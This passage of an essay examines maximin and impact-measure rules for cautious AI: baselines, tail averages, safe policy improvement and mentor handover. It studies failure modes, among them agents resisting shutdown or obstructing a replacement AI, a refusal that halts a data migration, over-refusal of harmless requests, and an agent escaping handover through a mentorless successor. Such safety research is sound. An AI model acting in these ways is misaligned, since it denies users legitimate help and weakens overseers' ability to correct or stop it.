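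The asteroid is a much bigger problem for penalties on change than for maximin measured from shutting down, because a penalty counts any difference from the default and maximin counts only losses. Deflecting the asteroid is worth far more than 0 under every hypothesis that rewards human survival, so a system with only such hypotheses would do it. But if the set contains both R and −R, deflection is worse than shutting down under one of them, so the system could stand by during a disaster it could easily prevent.

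There is also a moral dispute about omissions. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post by the researcher Victoria Krakovna under her forum name, compares several defaults. A commenter asked whether an impact measure should distinguish between killing someone by not acting and not saving them. Krakovna answered that the default describes what would happen without the agent, not what should happen. It is meant to avoid penalizing the agent for effects it didn't cause, so a death that would have happened even if the agent had never been deployed isn't part of its impact.

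That seems a reasonable account of blame, but designers also care about results. A hospital that buys an ambulance dispatch system wants patients to arrive, and will not be satisfied just because the system caused none of the deaths.

Blame also depends on when the default begins. In one of Vika's examples, the agent has accelerated towards its destination and will keep moving at a constant speed unless it brakes, with a red light ahead and a pedestrian in danger. If the default is doing nothing in the latest step, hitting the pedestrian is part of the default and the agent has no incentive to brake, even though its own acceleration caused the danger.

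### Estimating what would have happened

To use shutdown as a baseline, the system has to predict what would happen if it shut down. According to the forum post, this is hard because the outcome can depend on, for example, how likely people are to build a good AI later. The system needs a prediction for each hypothesis, and worst-case choice is sensitive to errors in any of these predictions.

Suppose an action is truly 1 point better than shutting down under each of 100 hypotheses, and the system estimates each gap with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that all 100 estimates are above 0 is about 10%, so the system will usually shut down even though the action is good under every hypothesis. With 10 hypotheses, the chance is about 79%. Errors shared by all the hypotheses would cause fewer mistaken shutdowns.

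The same errors can let harmful actions through. Suppose an action is clearly good under every hypothesis except one, where it is 1 point worse than shutting down. The system will wrongly accept it about 2.3% of the time. If it considers 100 such actions, the chance that at least one looks acceptable is about 90%. The floor is therefore weaker for a system that considers more actions.

Small actions can also have large and unpredictable consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the choice of apricots over biscuits changes the result. They don't want this to count as high impact, because many other small events could have done the same. They propose counting only effects that the AI could predict beforehand.

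Penalizing an agent for how much difference its actions make works if the agent is a weak predictor. Lindner and colleagues argue that it works less well as the agent gets better at foreseeing detailed consequences. An agent that can trace how its movements alter the weather will find that nearly every ordinary action makes a large difference. It will then do nothing if the penalty is heavy. If the penalty is light, it may cause real damage that the measure can't distinguish from harmless changes in the weather. Describing the world in coarser terms helps somewhat, but even a coarse description would include whether there is a storm.

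Maximin over a sensible set of candidate reward functions avoids part of this problem, because none of them rewards the weather for its own sake. But a broad set probably includes some that do.

### What happens after a system stays idle

An idle system doesn't leave the world unchanged if its owners want the work done. They may adjust the system until it acts, or buy a less cautious one. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the AI's switch-on signal fails, the designers will probably try again, so even the world they treat as having no AI is likely to have one soon. They suggest the designer could keep the AI from taking those later attempts into account.

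Suppose that if the system stays idle, there is a 50% chance that its owners replace it with one that takes A, and otherwise nothing happens. Staying idle is then worth half of A's value.

| Action | R1 | R2 | R1 measured from N | R2 measured from N | Lowest measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | −2 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | −1 | 6 | −1 |

B now scores one point below N under R1, because the replacement might have taken A. The system therefore stays idle and leaves the choice to a less careful system, although plain maximin on the unadjusted values would still choose B. This happens whenever the chance of replacement is above 40%.

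If the likely replacement is bad under both hypotheses, the effect is reversed. If it has a 20% chance of being adopted and a value of −50, staying idle is worth −10. A then clears the floor by 20 points under R1 and 8 under R2, although under R2 it is worse than having no system at all. A system that reasons this way can excuse a harmful action on the grounds that someone else would have done something worse. Leaving replacements out of the calculation removes both effects, but the guarantee then refers to a world that the designers don't expect.

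The less careful replacement may be the same system with different settings. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the obvious way to get work out of a low-impact AI, which is to start with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI acts. They think this is unsafe. The designers could reduce the penalty a million times with no effect, and the next reduction could skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behaviour. In some cases no safe range may exist, because people will notice and discuss anything the AI does, and the AI can predict that. It must then either do nothing or have a large impact.

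The objection counts against idleness as a default even though a defender can fairly blame the owners for these failures, because the designer has to plan for the owners as they are. It is weaker if the system can ask for help instead of stopping, an option that belongs with the proposed changes to the rule.

### Protecting the status quo

Naiff and Goel explain that if the default is the agent's starting state, the agent gains by undoing changes that other people make. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of work at DeepMind, reports this kind of interference in a small simulated world called Sushi, under two of the penalties it compares. It also describes a simpler penalty that depended on whether the agent could still return to its starting state. In Sushi the agent never could, so the penalty was always at its maximum and only discouraged movement. Every destination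 got the same penalty, much as maximin scores all actions equally when they share the same disastrous worst case.

Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start removes its incentive to undo other people's changes, but it leads to offsetting, in which the agent reverses its own good work. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward the agent puts it back on the belt. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can do serious harm if other people have since made plans that depend on it.

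Measuring an agent's effects against inaction in the latest step stops it from offsetting them, even when offsetting would be useful. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty. They conclude that none of these defaults allows useful offsetting while preventing the harmful kind.

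Comparing with the current state gives the agent an even worse incentive. A commenter on Vika's post pointed out that a running agent can still avoid being switched off, so this comparison would heavily penalize it for letting someone switch it off.

The shutdown-normalized rule gives some protection against an AI obstructing its replacement. A commenter on the forum post described a case where one utility function in the set is wrong, and the AI foresees that people will notice and build a new AI without it. The old AI might then try to stop them. The author replied that the status quo already includes people building the new AI, so obstructing it would lower the value of the functions the new AI serves. This protects the new AI only if its own utility function is in the old AI's set, so a new goal that the designers hadn't thought of would be unprotected.

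The protection also depends on when the designer fixes the zero point. Suppose the system acts and the value under R2 falls to 3 points below the original zero. If the zero stays where it was, shutting down scores −3 under R2 and a repair that recovers 2 points scores −1, so the system will prefer the repair even if someone has just told it to stop. The forum post describes this danger for a version of its rule in which the system also pursues a main goal. Resetting the zero to "shut down now" removes the incentive to resist shutdown, but then the system has no reason to fix damage it has already caused.

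### Refusals by language models

A refusal can seem like the safest null action because it is only words. Naiff and Goel use ChatGPT in early 2023 as an example. Its developers had used human feedback to keep it out of certain conversations, such as acting as a romantic partner, and it replied that it was not designed for them. Naiff and Goel treat this reply as a no-op and think the developers accepted that some users would lose something valuable in order to lower the risk of harm. They also note that users had found many ways around the refusals.

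These refusals came from training, not from a maximin calculation. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask about a household chemical would misuse the answer. Each misuse loses 200 points, and each honest use gains 1, so answering gains about 0.8 points per question on average. A system that applied maximin to the two possibilities, an honest user and a malicious one, would refuse even if only one user in a billion were malicious. A language model that answers ordinary questions about chemicals must in effect give some weight to how likely misuse is.

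Training can nevertheless make a model refuse too often, for a different reason. If raters penalise a harmful answer much more than a useless one, training encourages the model to refuse any request that resembles a dangerous one, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process. Changing the zero point of a reward hypothesis would not fix this, but better examples and ratings might. Developers can also reward helpfulness directly, so that an unnecessary refusal scores lower. Marklund and colleagues mention reward functions based on a written constitution for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour.

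A refusal isn't worth 0 under every hypothesis either. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a refusal may leave them to guess. It may leave them worse off than if the model had never existed, because they might otherwise have read the label or called a pharmacist before starting. Refusing partway through a longer task can be like shutting down a moving car. A coding agent that moves half of a company's records to a new database and then declines to continue may leave neither database usable.

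The number of refusals therefore doesn't measure safety by itself. A model can refuse many harmless questions and still answer dangerous ones that a user has disguised.

### What would settle the disagreement

Whether a particular system can stop safely is mostly an engineering question. Its designers can interrupt it at random moments in simulation, try each kind of inaction available to it, and measure the damage. If one kind is harmless at every moment, the moving-car objection doesn't apply to that system. The designers would need to repeat the test after deployment, since inaction can become more dangerous as people come to depend on the system.

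Defenders of inaction tend to assume that things go fairly well without the system, while critics tend to think of emergencies, such as an approaching asteroid or a patient who needs an ambulance. For tasks that recur, operators can withhold the system in randomly chosen cases and compare the results, which would also test the system's predictions about what happens when it shuts down. Nobody can run such a trial for a single decision with very large stakes, so the two sides would have to compare forecasts.

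Testing the argument about replacement requires records of what people do after a system stays idle or refuses. A refusal prevents little harm if most users then get the same answer from another model. It prevents more if most of them give up, but it also leaves honest users worse off. For language models, it would be useful to measure how often the same model refuses harmless requests and answers harmful ones, and what the users do next.

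No experiment can decide whether a system is to blame for harm that it fails to prevent, but designers may not need to settle that question. In situations where they would want the system to brake or send an ambulance, they can give inaction a low value under every candidate reward function.

How often the rule chooses inaction depends on which reward functions are in the admitted set. To test a set, designers could list actions that nearly everyone agrees are good, such as braking for a pedestrian, and others that nearly everyone agrees are bad. They could then count how many of the good actions the system refuses with that set and how many of the bad ones it allows. If no set does well on both counts, the critics are right that the guarantee sacrifices too much for that task.

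## Changes that let a worst-case rule act

If a worst-case system rejects good actions or scores them the same as bad ones, its designer can remove hypotheses, average over several bad cases instead of using only the worst, add a second goal, measure gains over a familiar policy, or let someone else take over. We can try each change on the running example, which starts with R1 and R2 and then adds D, H or −R1.

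| Action | R1 | R2 | D | H | −R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | 0 | 0 | −100 | −99 | 0 |
| A | 10 | −2 | −100 | −100 | −10 |
| B | 4 | 5 | −100 | −100 | −4 |

With R1 and R2 alone, maximin chooses B. Adding D makes all three actions tie, and adding either H or −R1 makes maximin choose N.

### Removing hypotheses

The most direct change is to leave the troublesome hypothesis out, but the designer needs a reason to do so. Someone who already does the task well can supply one. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, keep only the reward functions under which an expert's policy is close to the best. If $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, a reward function $R$ stays in the set when

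$$\max_{\pi}V(\pi,R)-V(\pi_E,R)\le\varepsilon$$

The left side is the expert's regret under $R$, and ε is the largest regret the designer thinks the expert might have. The system then applies maximin to the remaining reward functions.

Suppose the expert takes A and ε is 8. The expert's regret is 0 under R1, 7 under R2 and 10 under −R1, so the expert's choice rules out only −R1. Maximin then chooses B instead of copying the expert, because R2 is still possible and A does badly under it.

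This test doesn't rule out D or H. Under D every action is equally good, so the expert's regret is always 0 and D passes for any ε. Under H the regret of taking A is 1, so H passes too. Demonstrations can prevent the inaction that reversed goals cause, but they leave the tie under D and the one-point preference for N under H.

Statements about a policy's value can rule out more candidate reward functions. Huang and colleagues also let the agent's knowledge take the form of inequalities, such as a lower limit on that value. If a user is sure that B is worth at least 0, that one statement removes D, H and −R1. But the statement only makes sense if zero means the same thing under every hypothesis, which the designer often can't assume.

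In Huang and colleagues' test, an expert moved around a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the system then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that also contained a fifth. The maximin policy favoured the same terrains as the expert and never entered the fifth. A comparison system that gave the fifth terrain a random reward did cross it. A constant negative reward could have made all routes tie, but no tie appeared. Perhaps reaching the goal ended the run, in which case even a uniform penalty would favour short routes.

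In a second experiment, the system balanced a pole on a moving cart, with an unfamiliar block on each side of the centre. It first learned from an expert who kept to the right when only the blue block, on the left, was present. The system then avoided both blocks and stayed in a narrow band near the centre. When it also learned from an expert who moved past the yellow block, on the right, when only that block was present, it ranged further to the right. The extra demonstration ruled out reward functions that made the yellow block harmful, which gave the system more room to act.

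The designer now risks removing the correct hypothesis. If R2 is correct, the expert who takes A is 7 points short of the best action. With ε at 5, only R1 remains, and the system takes A, which is really worth −2. With ε at 10, −R1 is a candidate again and the system does nothing. In this example ε has to be at least 7 and below 10, so the designer must know fairly accurately how good the expert is.

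A designer can also drop improbable hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that adds hypotheses to a set, starting with the most probable given the evidence, until their total probability exceeds β. Suppose R1 and R2 have 49% each and D has 2%. At β = 95% the agent keeps only R1 and R2 and chooses B. At β = 99% it must also keep D, and the tie returns. This method relies on probabilities, which worst-case choice was supposed to avoid.

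### Building caution into an average

Bayesians argue that if there is a good reason to expect a minimum to work better than an average, the designer can account for that reason in the average. A designer who fears that averaging will sacrifice something important can ask how bad the loss would be and how much they would give up to avoid it, then adjust the values or probabilities to match.

For example, suppose the designer wants maximin because A's −2 under R2 stands for the loss of something essential. Then −2 understates the loss. If the designer changes it to −50 and averages, A beats B only when the probability of R1 is above 0.90, up from 0.54 in the original table. The system then avoids A unless R2 is very unlikely.

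An average can also represent different kinds of value. Some features of the world add value steadily, some are essential to everything else, and some, such as suffering, are disastrous beyond a certain point. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 features is essential and nobody knows which. Destroying one of them loses 1/1,024 of everything else on average, so a system that averages will do it only if the rest grows by more than about 0.1%. A system that uses the minimum treats destroying any feature as if it were the essential one, so it will give up almost any gain elsewhere to protect all 1,024.

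Defenders of worst-case choice can reply that the designer has no basis for the −50. At −20, the threshold for A would be 0.81 instead of 0.90, and the example gives no reason to prefer either value. People may also make more mistakes writing an elaborate average than taking a minimum over a short list. A Bayesian would want to include that possibility in the average, but estimating one's own future mistakes is harder than estimating the value of A.

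By Grand-Clément's result, when the system can randomize, a maximin choice is also the best choice for some weighted average of the hypotheses. For R1 and R2, that average gives R1 a weight of 7/13. If A were worth 20 under R1 instead of 10, the weight would fall to 7/23 with no change in the evidence for R1, so the weights can't be defended as beliefs. A defender of maximin can only reply that they were never meant as beliefs, and that they serve to guarantee about 4.46 points, or 4.70 in the changed example, whichever hypothesis is correct.

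The Bayesian argument does not prove that some average always does at least as well as a worst-case rule. It is strongest when the designer can say what might go wrong, because the designer can then also give it a rough probability, and weaker when the designer only suspects that the hypotheses contain some mistake. Neither method protects a feature that no hypothesis mentions.

### Averaging over the worst cases

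A compromise is to score each action by its average outcome over the worst fraction of cases, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply it to reward functions inferred from demonstrations. They object that planning for the worst reward function treats the world as completely adversarial, and that optimizing only for unlikely events can produce a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

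If $q$ is the fraction, the score of an action is

$$T_q(a)=\max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma-\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;\sigma-V(a,R))\bigr]\right)$$

The best σ is roughly the value that separates the worst fraction from the rest. For example, if D has a probability of 2%, R1 and R2 have 49% each, and $q$ is 10%, then the worst tenth for B consists of D and 8 percentage points of R1, so σ is 4. The formula gives B a score of 4 − 10 × 0.02 × 104 = −16.8, which matches the average of −100 and 4 with weights of 2 and 8.

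The next table replaces D with H or −R1, again at 2%.

| Action | D, worst 1% | D, worst 10% | H, worst 10% | −R1, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | −100 | −20 | −19.8 | 0 |
| A | −100 | −21.6 | −21.6 | −3.6 |
| B | −100 | −16.8 | −16.8 | 2.4 |

When the fraction is 1%, the worst cases all come from D, so the actions still tie. At 10%, D lowers every score by the same amount, but the rest of the worst cases separate the actions, and B wins. A disaster shared by all actions stops causing a tie once the fraction exceeds its probability. B also wins at 10% with H or −R1 in the set. For H, the fraction has to exceed 2.5% because B must make up N's one-point advantage.

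The method therefore deals with all three problems, provided that the troublesome hypothesis is unlikely. Reversed goals often fail this condition, because behaviour can fit −R as well as R. If R1 and −R1 each have a probability of 40% and R2 has 20%, B's worst tenth averages −4 and the system chooses N. It would choose B only if the fraction averaged exceeded 80%.

Brown and colleagues note that it is NP-hard to find the policy with the best value at a given percentile, a measure that also ignores everything worse than that percentile. The best policy for the tail average, by contrast, is the solution of a linear program, which a computer can find in polynomial time. They also let the designer mix the tail average with the ordinary average:

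$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,T_q(\pi)$$

The system considers only the tail at λ = 0 and only the average at λ = 1. With D at 2% and a worst fraction of 1%, any λ above 0 breaks the tie in favour of B, because B has the highest average.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) uses a sampled version of the tail average. The method draws N reward functions at random, finds the k under which the policy scores lowest, improves the policy against the average of those k, and repeats with a new draw. A smaller k relative to N makes the system more cautious, and k = N gives the ordinary average. The reward functions come from neural networks trained on the same examples from different random starting weights.

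With D at 2%, a draw of 20 functions contains D about a third of the time. If k is 1, every action scores −100 in those draws, so they don't affect the choice. Nearly all the other draws contain both R1 and R2 and favour a policy that mostly takes B. Sampling therefore breaks a tie that a minimum over the full list would leave.

In the first experiment, the system saw handwritten digits and earned 1 point for naming the digit correctly. It could instead ask for help, which always earned 0.25. At the most cautious setting, 1-of-20, it asked for help with fewer than 2% of digits. The system then saw pictures of clothes and letters, which were new to it. When it worked out a policy for one picture at a time, it asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. Those rates were 46 and 69 times the average for systems that each relied on a single network's predictions. Many of the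 letters it tried to name, such as O and S, look like digits.

The system's caution depended on what the policy had to cover. When it computed one policy for all the clothes at once, it asked for help with at most 29% of them, and with 3% to 6% of letters. A likely reason is that a reward function that is bad on average across thousands of pictures need not be bad for any particular one.

In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive where obstacles appeared only at the side of the road, and then met obstacles on the road itself. The cautious versions drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others almost always drove at full speed. These results support the claim that a system can become cautious without a designer specifying which actions are safe. But the current implementation uses a table of states, must evaluate each policy exactly, and assumes a known model of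 how the world responds to the system's actions.

The tail average introduces a new risk because it relies on probabilities. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, stronger settings did not make the system more cautious, because the networks hadn't seen enough examples to learn that asking for help is reliably rewarded. The tail average also protects less against rare disasters than maximin does. With a worst fraction of 10%, the system chooses the earlier action worth 1,000 under R1 and −500 under R2 over B whenever the probability of R2 is below about 6.6%, whereas maximin would always refuse it.

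### A task reward for ties

Another option is to keep the minimum and add a small reward for doing the task. If $R_0$ is the task reward and $w$ is its weight, the system maximizes

$$\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}V(a,R)+w\,V(a,R_0)$$

Brown and colleagues' mixture is very similar to this, but uses the average in place of $R_0$. Suppose the designer uses R1 as the task reward.

| Action | Score with D added | Score with H added | Score with −R1 added |
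|---|---|---|---|
| N (null) | −100 | −99 | 0 |
| A | −100 + 10w | −100 + 10w | −10 + 10w |
| B | −100 + 4w | −100 + 4w | −4 + 4w |

With D in the set, the actions have the same minimum, so the task reward alone decides between them. A wins for any positive weight on the task reward, even one in a billion. A small weight therefore doesn't limit the task reward's influence, even if the designer chose it for that purpose. R2 has no effect on the choice, although A loses 2 points if R2 is correct.

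A search that finds more extreme actions makes this worse. Once D is in the set, an action worth 1,000 under R1 and −90 under R2 also has a lowest value of −100, so it ties with the others and then wins on the task reward. The system would be maximizing R1 with no protection against harms milder than −100, which the admitted set was supposed to prevent.

When H replaces D, the rule chooses A only if the weight on the task reward exceeds 0.1. With −R1 in the set, it chooses N for any weight below 1. This holds for any action worth $x$ under R1, because the action's lowest value is at most $-|x|$ and the task reward adds only $wx$. To make the system act, the designer then has to give the task reward more weight than the worst case.

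If the designer uses the average of R1 and R2 as the task reward instead, B wins the tie under D. The designer can also break a tie by comparing the actions' second-lowest values, which are 0 for N, −2 for A and 4 for B, so B wins again. This comparison also excludes C, the action from an earlier table worth −80 under R1 and −90 under R2, which an arbitrary tie-breaker might have picked. But the system compares second-lowest values only when the tie is exact, so a difference of 0.01 in its estimates under D would prevent the comparison.

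A soft minimum, which gives some weight to all the hypotheses and most to the worst, avoids the sharp distinction between ties and near-ties. The effective reward of Hahami and colleagues is one example, with a number β that sets how strongly the worst case dominates. With D at 2%, it gives the following results:

- At β = 1, all three actions score about −96.1. B is ahead by less than $10^{-41}$, which is far too little for a computer to register in ordinary arithmetic.
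- At β = 10, B is ahead of N by 0.008, so small errors in the estimates could reverse the order.
- At β = 50, N scores −6.0, A scores −2.9 and B scores −2.1, so B has a clear lead.

The soft minimum solves the problem only when β is large enough that the result is close to an average, and then it loses much of the protection a minimum gives.

### Improving on a known policy

Sometimes the designer already has a working policy, such as a company's current way of handling orders. The rule can then maximize the guaranteed gain over this baseline, which is the reference-value formula with the baseline as the reference. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) study this rule in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, for a system that is unsure which model of how the world responds to its actions is correct. They assume the system knows the reward function, and regard the extension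 to estimated rewards as straightforward. The baseline always scores 0, so the chosen policy never scores below 0. If the true model is among those the system considers, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

The rule from Petrik and colleagues compares both policies under the same model. A more common test accepts a new policy only if its worst case beats the baseline's best case. In their example, the best policy earns 11 under one model and −9 under another, while the baseline earns 10 and −10. The common test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the best policy, although it gains 1 point under both models. Their rule accepts it because the shared uncertainty cancels.

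The rule can also improve a policy in some states and leave it unchanged in others. Petrik and colleagues compared several methods, with different amounts of data, in a simulation based on customers using a website. With few samples, their approximate method did much better than the others because it kept the baseline policy wherever the model was unreliable. A method that treated the model as accurate could do far worse than the baseline.

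Finding the best policy under this rule is NP-hard. The approximate method assumes the baseline's effects are known exactly, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. This assumption is often reasonable because the data usually come from running the baseline. In offline learning, where a system learns from a fixed record, the designer may have to infer the baseline itself from the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses this case.

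In the running example, the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is B, the system keeps B whichever of D, H and −R1 the designer adds, because N and A each score lower than B under R1 or R2. The rule therefore defaults to B rather than to inaction, as maximin did.

Now suppose the baseline is C. N, A and B are all at least 80 points better than C under R1 and R2, but no better under D. All four actions then have a guaranteed gain of 0, so the rule gives the system no reason to leave C. With H instead of D, N has a guaranteed gain of 1 and the others have 0, so the system chooses N. Comparison with a baseline therefore rules out actions worse than the baseline, but the shared disaster and the bleak hypothesis remain obstacles to improvement. Minimax regret would choose B in both cases.

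The baseline also limits what the system can gain when goals conflict. Huang and colleagues describe a choice between a top route worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, and a bottom route worth 90 under both. The expert takes the top route, and a rule that must never do worse than the expert has to do the same, because the bottom route is worth 10 less under the first function. Maximin takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. A designer who chooses a baseline accepts its faults, and if the baseline does steady harm, the guarantee allows that harm to continue.

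### Handing over to a mentor

When the worst case is too bleak to guide the system, it can let someone else choose. Cohen and Hutter call this person a mentor, who may also be a program that the designer trusts. Their agent's hypotheses describe the whole environment, including rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It keeps the most probable hypotheses that cover a share β of its belief, and finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over them.
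2. It draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor's policy at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn.
3. It hands over to the mentor if that amount exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is 0.

If the worst-case value is 0, every policy earns nothing under at least one kept hypothesis. Maximin would then rate all policies the same, and the mentor breaks the tie. When the worst-case value is low but not 0, the random margin still causes frequent handovers. Suppose the mentor would earn 0.9, the worst-case value is 0.1, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent hands over when the margin is less than the 0.8 difference, which has a 40% chance of happening.

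Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the chance of a handover falls to 0. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened. For any such event E, they construct a hypothesis that agrees with the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. No evidence can count against this hypothesis more than against the truth before E happens. As long as the agent keeps it in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or hands over. If $w_E$ is the initial probability of this hypothesis, then

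$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause }E)\le\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If $w_E$ is one in a million, the designer needs β = 0.99999999 to bring this probability down to 1%. The guarantee covers catastrophes that nobody has thought to describe, and it makes good use of the bleak hypotheses that cause trouble elsewhere. But several conditions must hold:

- The agent starts with the true environment and the mentor's true policy among its hypotheses.
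- Every reward that the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive amount.
- A computer can recognize the event within the time and memory limits that define the agent's set of hypotheses.
- The mentor doesn't cause the catastrophe.

The performance and handover results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that their agent is intractable except with very simple sets of hypotheses.

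*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the minimum with an average and builds pessimism into the agent's probabilities, broadly in line with the Bayesian argument. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that some event will bring a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent that already earns close to 1 could therefore gain little from a new plan but lose a lot.

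The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value is −1 or lower. If it gives a probability $p$ to receiving −L from now on, its predicted value is at most $1-(L+1)p$, so with L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger a handover. The agent also hands over control at random to learn from its mentors, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

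Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, in all but a vanishing share of steps. They also prove that the agent's own plans will not cause an event before a mentor has caused it if L is at least $2^{K+C}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and $C$ is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L, so L = 999 covers only events for which $K+C$ is at most 9.

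Larger values of L weaken the performance guarantee, because part of the bound grows with the square of L. With one mentor, an L of 999, and an initial probability of $2^{-100}$ for the true environment, the bound is not useful until after more than $10^{25}$ steps. The agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but no computer can run it exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say it still needs experimental testing.

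The trigger also depends on the level of the predicted value, not on whether the choice matters. In the running example, with D at 10% and R1 and R2 at 45% each, B has the highest average, −5.95, so the system calls the mentor. But the mentor can do nothing about D, and the system would have chosen B anyway. If the designer added 10 to every value, the system would act on its own. An arbitrary zero point could therefore determine how often a person has to step in.

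Handing over control also requires a mentor who is available and can do better than a shutdown. If a self-driving car is approaching a bend, a driver who has been reading may not be able to take control in time. The mentor may also have to take over in a situation that no mentor would have got into, and Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the guarantee requires mentors to act safely even then.

Both agents avoid new events whether or not they are bad. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that this blocks some useful actions, including any result that requires outperforming the mentors. More adventurous mentors would allow more, if someone could verify that the mentors were safe. Neither proof rules out, in general, that the agent might get around the handover by building a successor that has no mentor. By the time someone takes over the original, they may be unable to stop the successor.
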